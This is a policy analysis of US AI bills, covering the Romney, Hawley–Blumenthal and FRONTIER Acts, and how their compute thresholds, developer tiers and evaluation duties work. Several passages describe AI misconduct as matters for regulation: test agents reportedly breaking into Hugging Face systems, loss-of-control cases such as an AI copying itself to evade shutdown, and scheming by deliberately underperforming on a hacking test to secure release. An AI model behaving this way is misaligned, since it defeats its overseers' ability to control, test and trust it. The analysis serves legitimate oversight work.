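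The requirement that American users have access to the model is new, and it creates a timing problem. The bill directs developers to reduce risks during training and to evaluate a model before deploying it, when the public does not yet have access. Unless a developer's own staff count as users, a model might not meet the definition until after those duties are supposed to apply. A court would probably avoid a reading that defeats the bill's purpose, but the wording "intended to be accessible" would have prevented the problem. The requirement also excludes a model that an American company trains at home and offers only abroad.

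The framework had left open who would re-evaluate the compute threshold. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce must send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The changes take effect only if Congress passes a new law. The bill calls this provision an "alternate definition", which is misleading because it contains no definition.

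The senators also replaced the license they had proposed in April with oversight by a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would receive each developer's evaluation and could start a review of up to 90 days. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the listed risks, it could prohibit deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill does not expressly make a developer wait for the review to finish, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. Waiting would matter most for a downloadable model, because copies can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

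### How the aims shaped the tests

The two groups of sponsors responded to different evidence. Beyer and Eshoo cited lawsuits and poor answers, which affect artists and ordinary users, while the senators cited officials' warnings about weapons. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, for example, had told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret might one day use AI to develop a novel chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators' letter and bill also cite a hearing that month before a subcommittee on emerging threats, where Hassan was the chair and Romney the senior Republican. King, whose office announced the bill in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), sat on the Armed Services Committee.

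A count of users makes sense for the harms in the transparency bill. For example, a model that gives biased answers about mortgages does more damage as more people use it. The number of users matters much less for weapons, because one capable and determined user could be enough. The Romney bill accordingly has no minimum number of users and no revenue test.

A bill's duties also affect how broad its definition can reasonably be. A company covered by mistake would have to publish some documents under the transparency bill, but under the Romney bill it would have to run weapons-related evaluations and may face a ban on its product, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. The senators wrote that new rules should not bar new entrants, and setting the threshold above every model then on the market was a simple way to protect them. Each bill's choice of agency also fits its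 duties. The FTC already handles deceptive business practices, while the Commerce office would work with agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

Beyer and Eshoo's definition included a national-security condition that their bill's consumer aim does not explain. They most likely copied it from the executive order. Beyer and his new cosponsors removed it in 2026.

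### What the list of fields adds and misses

The Romney bill's list of sensitive fields makes a difference only for specialized models above the threshold. A large general-purpose chatbot meets the second condition because it is general-purpose, whether or not it can handle chemistry. Among specialized models, the list covers a system that only designs proteins but not one that only forecasts the weather.

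However, the list cannot cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a serious gap in biology, where specialized models have been much smaller than the largest chatbots. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that people could use biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get dangerous DNA sequences past screening. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, reported in 2024 that training the model's largest version had taken about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the bill's threshold.

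The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The senators adopted only the order's general threshold and made a model's field an additional condition for coverage, whereas the order had used it to lower the threshold. The order's approach seems better suited to a bill about biological weapons, though it would also cover more academic laboratories.

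The listed risks matter more in the bill's duties than in its definition, because the Commerce office may require evaluations only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had praised the framework but asked for a wider scope. It argued that increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people, because such systems may be hard to control. Under the bill, the office could study these risks and report on them to Congress, but it could not make a developer test for them, even in a model the definition covers, unless they overlap with a listed risk such as hacking.

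The House members' letter of September 2026 describes how hundreds of OpenAI's internal test agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cyber evaluation might have detected some of the abilities they used. But the Romney bill requires that evaluation only before a model leaves its developer's custody, which might have been too late for agents still in testing.

The bill's evaluations could also become easier to pass over time. Evaluators would compare a model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. That person may still use any model below the threshold, so the baseline rises as smaller models improve. A new large model then appears to add less danger, even if its abilities are the same.

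## Advanced AI in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Romney bill, introduced nine months earlier, used the same threshold but also set conditions on a model's design and availability.

The bill would create a program to track risks to national security, civil liberties and labor protections, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Hawley's office. A compute threshold suits tracking risks to national security better than risks to civil liberties or labor protections. The bill would not cover a system that screens job applicants if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, even though such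 a system can harm workers.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on September 15, 2026, the two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

### What counts toward the threshold

Because the definition's only condition is training compute, a nonprofit that trains a video generator with 1.5 × 10^26 operations has the same duties as OpenAI, even if the generator can only animate cartoons.

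The bill is less clear about which operations count. The threshold probably does not include those used to run a model after training, because it applies to the computing power with which a system "was trained". However, the bill defines "computing power" as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. If the threshold counted all of these uses, a small model could qualify as advanced by answering enough questions.

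The wider definition could matter when running a model is part of training it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the computing power goes into the attempts. Because the bill treats running a model as a use of computing power, the Department of Energy would have a good argument for counting the computing power used in the attempts.

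The bill also doesn't specify whether to count fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually more specialized set of data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, the first and largest training run. They point out that developers often fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring it. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The most they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Still, adding 14% for fine-tuning to a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would bring its total to about 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The European Union's AI Act instead recommends counting both fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

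The argument that later training is too small to matter has weakened since 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced in July 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training for Grok 4. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning, the bill covers the model only if both count toward its threshold. The most natural reading is that both count, because reinforcement learning is training and the bill doesn't limit the meaning of that word.

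How the definition applies is less clear when a second company does the fine-tuning. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^24. The modified model has used 1.01 × 10^26 operations in total, so the second company could be the developer of an advanced system even though the first is not. Beyer's 2026 transparency bill avoids this by counting later training only if the same company does it.

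### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run is also covered.

Because the bill covers owners, a company can't escape it by buying a finished model instead of training one. An ordinary chatbot subscriber doesn't own the system and has no duties. It's less clear whether someone who downloads a free copy of a model's weights owns the system, since that person usually has only a license to use the copy.

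Because the bill also covers companies that modify advanced AI, it could affect many small companies. A start-up with five employees that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and substantially modifies it to answer tax questions would be a covered developer. The bill doesn't define "substantially". The Secretary of Energy could ask the start-up for the original training data, which it never had. The department would probably not fine a company for failing to hand over something it doesn't have, but the bill has no exception for this.

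Apps raise a similar problem. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so one could argue that a program built around a large model is also an advanced system and that its maker is a developer. The better reading is probably that only the model was "trained", but a court would have to decide.

### Testing without a passing grade

Under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without taking part in the Energy Department's program and supplying the materials the Secretary requests for it. To deploy means to release, sell or otherwise give access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing its weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. In the Romney bill, $1 million a day was the maximum fine for failing to comply.

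The program would test models for dangerous behavior, including by using "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and would give the developer a formal report of the risks it found. A developer that took part and answered every request could release its model whatever the results. It could do so even the day after tests showed that the model readily helps with chemical weapons.

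A review on the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to turn into active regulation. Calling it de facto regulation is fair, given the ban on deployment and the fines. But active regulation is not certain to follow, because the department would need a new law to reject a system based on its test results.

However, the department could have a good deal of influence over when a system is released. The bill doesn't define participation and gives no deadline for finishing the tests. If participation means waiting for the results, a slow or understaffed program could delay a release for months. The Romney bill, by contrast, limited its office's review to 90 days.

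The bill's start and end dates also cause problems. The department has 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but the bill doesn't delay the duty to participate. On a literal reading, a company that already sells access to an advanced system could not comply until the program existed. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill doesn't end the duty to participate.

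The duties would be a heavy burden on anyone covered by mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes Senator Blackburn's discussion draft, which copies the Hawley–Blumenthal program almost word for word. The essay raises concerns about the security of model weights, noting that intruders breached the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014 and that in July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. It also objects that the program has no new funding and duplicates the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation.

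The security objection is serious, although the bill doesn't require every developer to hand over its weights. The Secretary may ask for them only if the program needs them, and evaluators can run many tests while a model stays on its developer's servers. But the bill neither makes that the normal procedure nor sets security standards for any weights the department holds. As for duplication, voluntary testing is of little use if a company refuses it, which is presumably why the senators wrote in their September 2026 letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

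### Loss of control and scheming

The bill defines dangerous behavior in detail and also defines artificial superintelligence, but these definitions only determine what the program tests for. A system's behavior does not affect whether the bill covers it.

The program would estimate how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". One kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system does any of the following:

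- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario therefore covers both a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French and a system that copies itself to another company's servers to avoid being switched off. Almost every chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction, so the program would have to rank incidents by severity to produce useful figures.

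An AI system engages in "scheming behavior" when it deceives its designers or operators, such as by hiding its abilities or trying to undermine their oversight. A model is scheming if it deliberately does badly on a hacking test so that its developer will release it. A sales chatbot that lies to a customer is not scheming unless the customer also counts as an operator.

Other adverse incidents include threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that a foreign adversary will weaponize a system. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes weaponization and loss of control as the risks the bill would test for. But the bill would exempt a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from the tests, even if its developer had found it scheming.

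### Systems still in the laboratory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had wanted the Romney framework to cover loss of control, got much of what it wanted from this bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the blog of MIRI's governance team, calls the bill "a big step in the right direction", though it gives only its author's views. The post especially praises disclosure before deployment, the attention to superintelligence and the requirement to produce a plan within 360 days for permanent federal oversight. The plan could recommend licensing or a new agency, and the bill's evaluation program would also develop options that might include nationalization.

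The author mainly criticizes the bill for requiring no disclosure before a company starts training a system or uses it internally. A dangerous system could cause harm while it is still inside the company, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. The author also wanted the permanent plan to cover superintelligence projects in other countries.

The criticism is partly right, because internal use is not deployment and the ban on deployment doesn't apply to it. But the duties to participate and to answer the Secretary's requests don't depend on deployment. Once training has passed 10^26 operations, the Secretary could ask for information about a system that only employees use, and could fine a developer that refused, as long as the system was for use in commerce.

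The bill is less clear about whether its duties apply before training reaches the threshold. It defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to begin a training run, which suggests the sponsors wanted the duties to start early. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with enough compute, and no such system exists at the start of a run. The sponsors could have solved this by covering systems that a developer "is training or intends to train" above the threshold.

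The post also overstates how much developers have to disclose before release. It describes the disclosure as essentially all information about a system, but a developer has to provide only what the Secretary asks for, plus whatever participation itself involves.

The post praises the bill for covering the most advanced AI systems but does not discuss the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Whether the bill covers those systems depends on how well training compute identifies them.

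### How well training compute tracks danger

Heim and Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds, arguing that more training compute generally produces more capable models, which people can misuse in more harmful ways and are likely to rely on more. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works.

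The threshold also leaves out companies that can't afford a very large training run. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip when they wrote, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so about 26,000 of them would need 20 weeks to reach 10^26. Newer chips are several times faster, but students and small start-ups still won't reach the threshold unintentionally.

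The most common objection to a compute threshold is that training methods keep improving, so a model with the same abilities needs less compute each year. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will need about 2.8 × 10^24. A model far below the threshold could then pose the danger that led Congress to choose that threshold.

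Efficient models already exist. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 and said it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

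Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. Better methods also help the companies with the most compute, whose models are likely to remain the most capable. This is a good reply if the purpose is to study the newest abilities first, but a poor one if it is to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, away from the public, because that ability is just as dangerous when another company develops it later.

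Reinforcement learning and other improvements after pre-training raise a related problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Counting every operation would help only when the improvement took a lot of computing, and some methods, such as giving a model better tools, take very little.

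A company can also use more compute when a model is running. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. If it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2 × 10^16, or 200 times as many. The extra reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

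Running many copies of a model has a similar effect. In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" as a reason to pass the bill. Their definition would cover a swarm if its underlying model exceeded the threshold, but not a thousand copies of a smaller model, because the definition doesn't depend on how many copies a company runs or how long they work. Training compute is probably still some guide to what a swarm could do, since a stronger model usually makes better use of extra time, but that isn't a reason to ignore the number of copies.

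Distillation may be the hardest case for the threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, and the student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The bill doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable. Distillation weakens that argument, although a student usually falls short of its teacher on at least some tasks. If the bill covers the teacher, the department will have had a chance to test it, but those tests won't show whether the student has the same safeguards.

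Most leading developers do not publish their training compute. This makes it difficult for researchers to judge where the threshold should be, but a regulator could still apply it by demanding the figure. Unlike Biden's executive order, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't expressly require a company to notify the department when a training run passes 10^26 operations. It also places no duties on cloud providers, which could confirm the total. The Secretary could therefore ask a known developer for its records but might not know that a new one exists.

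Even with the records, people may disagree about the count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the methods for counting operations are unclear for some types of systems. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method but consider the details unimportant, because the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for research on trends, but for a company at 9.8 × 10^25 operations by one method and 1.02 × 10^26 by another, the choice of method could make a difference of $1 million a day.

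These objections are much stronger against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger than against one that uses it to decide whom to examine first. Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold as an initial filter, then testing a model's capabilities to determine what precautions it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against using compute by itself for high-stakes decisions, because compute is a less direct indicator of risk than capability is.

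The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mostly follows this advice, because crossing the threshold leads to testing and disclosure rather than a finding that the system is dangerous. The larger fault is that the program covers only systems that cross the threshold. The Secretary could not require a small model's developer to take part, even if researchers discovered that the model could design a new pathogen.

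### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

When Biden's order adopted the 10^26 figure in October 2023, no known model was estimated to have used that much training compute. By April 2025, two publicly available models had exceeded it and about 30 had exceeded 10^25, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 released models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Under their assumptions, there is a 10% chance that the number will fall outside this range. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then estimated how much of it developers would use to train released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

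A precise count for late 2026 isn't possible because so many developers keep their figures secret. Growth at a constant percentage rate from two models in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028 would give roughly ten by the end of 2026. This is only an interpolation, and the true number could easily be several times higher or somewhat lower.

The forecast could be too low or too high. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out less prominent ones, so they think their median is more likely to be too low. But the pattern of compute use they relied on dates from before developers began putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and long reasoning. If companies now use a smaller share of their compute for very large pre-training runs, fewer models may pass 10^26 in pre-training than they forecast.

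The number of systems under the bill could also differ from the number of models in the forecast. Kumar and Manning don't count versions that other companies modify, but the bill covers anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system. If 50 companies each substantially modify one large downloadable model, the forecast would include one model, but the bill would cover 51 developers. The forecast also leaves out models that companies train but never release, and includes some available only in other countries, such as China.

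The claim that the threshold covers only a few firms was therefore accurate in 2025, when the senators introduced the bill, but may not be by 2028. The number of covered firms will grow more slowly than the number of covered models, since the largest developers release several each, but cheaper chips will bring in companies with fewer resources.

### Changing the threshold by joint resolution

Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold because they make smaller runs more dangerous, but growth in the number of covered models is a reason to raise it, especially if tests show that most of them pose little risk. Heim and Koessler consider both changes possible and recommend reviewing the threshold as evidence accumulates.

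The sponsors evidently knew about the problem. Their bill requires the Secretary to include in the plan for permanent oversight strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", and to update the plan every year. The Secretary may also propose, by rule, a new definition of an advanced system, which could lower the number, raise it or replace it with a test of capability. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an official may only raise certain thresholds.

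But a new definition takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires the same steps as passing a bill, including the President's signature or a veto override. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and has no special procedure to prevent delay. In the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, 41 senators could keep the old definition in place.

The Secretary might decide that models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations need testing, take a year to write the rule, and then wait another year for Congress to approve it. In those two years, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of nine, or 36 at the faster rate, so the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect. If Congress did not act, the threshold would stay at 10^26.

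The procedure gives the Secretary little power, because Congress could change the definition through ordinary legislation anyway. In practice, it would help by giving Congress a finished text to vote on, based on the program's tests. The process would be much faster if the new definition took effect unless Congress rejected it. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can move its 10^25 threshold in either direction.

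There is still a reasonable argument for involving Congress. The program requires companies to surrender trade secrets, and its fines have no upper limit. A Secretary acting alone could bring hundreds of companies into it by lowering the threshold. A Secretary sympathetic to the industry could also raise the threshold until it covered nobody. A compromise would be to let the Secretary move the threshold within limits that Congress set in advance, for example between 10^25 and 10^27, and require congressional approval for anything beyond them.

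The threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning studied a definition that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. They expect this to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 models, so the program's workload would be fairly stable. But the threshold would rise whenever a company exceeded the largest run, and some models would drop out of coverage without having become any safer. Someone would also need to know the size of the largest run, which is hard to establish when developers keep it secret.

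## Frontier models and developer size in the FRONTIER Act of 2026

The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but crossing it has milder consequences for most companies. A company that trains a model above the threshold becomes a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. Heavier duties depend on how much the company earns and how much it spends on AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, but by early December Trahan had a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined.

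### Frontier models and frontier developers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "substantial modification". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves open whether computing used for later training counts.

The count's inclusion of substantial modifications is confusing because the bill elsewhere defines them as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Changes like these need little or no training, so they add almost nothing to the total. The sponsors probably meant further training of any kind.

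A model also has to be general enough to count as a foundation model. A system that can only design proteins is not a frontier model, even if its training took 5 × 10^26 operations. This is a strange gap in a bill so focused on biological weapons. The Romney bill avoided this gap by covering large specialized models in such fields.

A frontier developer is any entity, including a nonprofit, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. This should cover a company in the middle of its first large training run. But the bill defines a foundation model as one that somebody has already made available or used in commerce, which could exclude a model still in training. A court would probably not read that definition so literally that the words about beginning to train had no effect.

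### Duties by tier

| Tier | Size test, over the preceding 36 months | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
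| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The revenue and spending thresholds are three-year totals that include affiliates. A company that earns $17 million a year and spends $340 million a year on AI development is therefore a large developer. To be very large, it would need to average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion a year in spending. The bill measures both on the first day of each month, so a growing company can move up a tier in any month. It then has 90 days to comply, or longer if the bill's initial deadlines haven't passed.

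The bill defines AI development spending as money a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers. Many data centers are used both to develop models and to run them, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost. A company that spent $12 billion on data centers and used half their capacity for training could argue that only $6 billion counts, which would keep it out of the top tier.

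The lowest tier has light duties. A frontier developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also describe any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller developer can publish a complete report without having tested its model.

The upper tiers face two main outside checks. A large developer's auditor reports each year on whether the company has followed its own framework. If the framework promises only two days of testing whether a model can help with chemical weapons, the company can pass by doing just that, though the government would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and reports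 at least every six months.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organizations. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the first license goes to an organization that can take on a client. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that license. If no organization has both the expertise and the required independence from the AI industry, the top tier's main duty would never take effect.

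A verification organization can recommend changes but can't block a release. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response. The bill doesn't itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary must set rules for when corrective action is mandatory.

Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by issuing an emergency order against a developer in any tier whose model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. An order could restrict internal use as well as release, and violating it would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day.

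Unlike the coverage definition, an emergency order accounts for distillation by extending to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, even if their training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so a competitor that had independently trained a small model on the same outputs could keep selling it.

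### How catastrophic risk directs the duties

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- provides assistance that is not publicly available for developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
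- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under the bill's definition, an AI agent that steals $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency on its own causes a catastrophe, because property includes intangible property. A hoax that reduces the total value of shares by $100 billion does not, because the bill excludes losses in equity value. A chatbot that encourages 200 people in different cities to harm themselves does not either, because those are separate incidents.

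The bill also excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot already gives it. This partly avoids the rising baseline in the Romney bill, but the developer could still argue that a free chatbot's help is "publicly available" and so falls outside the weapons item.

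None of this affects whether the bill covers a company. The bill's tiers are based on training compute and developer size, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes its obligations as depending on what a system can do. A general model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is outside the bill even if it can help someone make a pathogen, while a harmless one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is covered, and its developer has the same duties as any other developer of the same size.

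Catastrophic risk instead determines what the covered companies must address. A large developer's framework must set thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk and explain how the results affect decisions to release the model or use it internally. The regular summaries and the verification organizations' work concern the same risk.

Incident reporting is broader because a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, regardless of how much harm results. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI would still have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had lost control of a frontier model. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether an agent that briefly left its test environment qualifies.

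Verification organizations would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which exist when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage has an expected loss of $500 million. If its anticipated benefits were worth $2 billion, it would pass, even if another $10 million of safeguards would halve the risk. Ordinary negligence law would usually require a company to take such a cheap precaution. Popular products would also meet the standard more easily, because benefits grow with the number of users.

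### The change from the June draft

The sponsors had used a simpler size test in their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026. The draft had a single upper tier for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) describes the threshold as annual revenue and expects the tier to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

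The figure had already appeared in a state bill. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate earlier in 2026, would have placed its heaviest duties on developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Under the draft, every company in the upper tier had to publish a framework and hire a licensed verification organization. The July bill separates those duties. It lowers the revenue test for publishing a framework and raises the size test for hiring a verification organization. The new spending test also excludes some companies. The table applies both versions to three invented companies that have each trained a frontier model and whose finances stay the same for three years.

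| Annual revenue | Annual AI development spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $700 million | Basic duties | Framework and annual audit |
| $600 million | $300 million | Framework and verification | Basic duties |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | Framework and verification | Framework and annual audit |

The company in the last row spends $6 billion on AI development in three years but would not have to hire a licensed verification organization. Its framework would still have to cover the use of a third party to assess how well its safeguards work, but the bill doesn't require the third party to be licensed or to send its findings to the government. The July bill is stricter in other ways, such as cutting the usual deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

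### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion in three years and trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, but has sold nothing. Its spending is three times the minimum for a large developer, but it has only the basic duties because a large developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. If it never releases the model, it doesn't even have to publish a report. It can let the model run most of its research without writing a framework or telling the government about the risks of internal use, unless an incident occurs.

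Such a company is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product.

The laboratory's position might change if a rich company owned it, because the bill adds up the revenue of affiliates. However, the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this includes a parent that owns the laboratory through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. The sponsors presumably meant "directly or indirectly", the wording company lawyers normally use.

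An eight-person firm might download an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then use 10^22 more to fine-tune it for drafting insurance letters. The bill's count includes the original training run as well as the fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On that reading, the firm would have trained a frontier model and would be a frontier developer.

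The firm could reply that a frontier developer is an entity that trained a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and that the firm itself used only a tiny fraction of that amount. This reading fits the sponsors' aims better, but the counting rule supports the opposite reading. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is clearer because its definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

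If the bill covers the firm, it would have to publish a short report and notify the government of serious incidents, which is manageable work. But its maximum fine would be $1 million a day, the same as for the largest developers.

A large incumbent technology company that earns $80 billion a year, spends $15 billion a year on AI development and has trained several frontier models would be a very large developer by a wide margin. It would have all the duties in the bill, both for models it sells and for those it uses only internally.

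The company's size matters only because it has crossed the compute threshold. If its largest model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, the company would have no duties. The small firm with its insurance letters might then have more obligations than a company thousands of times larger.

### The case for tiering by size

The sponsors present the tiers mainly as protection for small companies. In the release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin (Republican, Florida) argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". He said the bill would cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leave smaller companies free to work on technology. Obernolte likewise said the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models.

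This approach is practical because a continuing outside assessment is expensive, and a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford one. Qualified verification organizations will also be scarce at first, so it makes sense to send them to the companies that spend the most on development, which generally have the most capable models. However, spending is no better a measure of danger than compute is.

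The revenue test is harder to defend. Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also describes the tiers as based on spending. A spending test alone would match both descriptions and would cover the pre-revenue laboratory. The $1 billion spending threshold already excludes developers that can't afford an audit. A company with revenue does have customers, who could be harmed or could misuse the model, but the risks the bill addresses from internal use, theft of weights and loss of control don't depend on having customers.

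The phrase "handful of companies" also describes only the upper tiers. The lowest tier has no minimum developer size, and more developers will fall into it as training gets cheaper.

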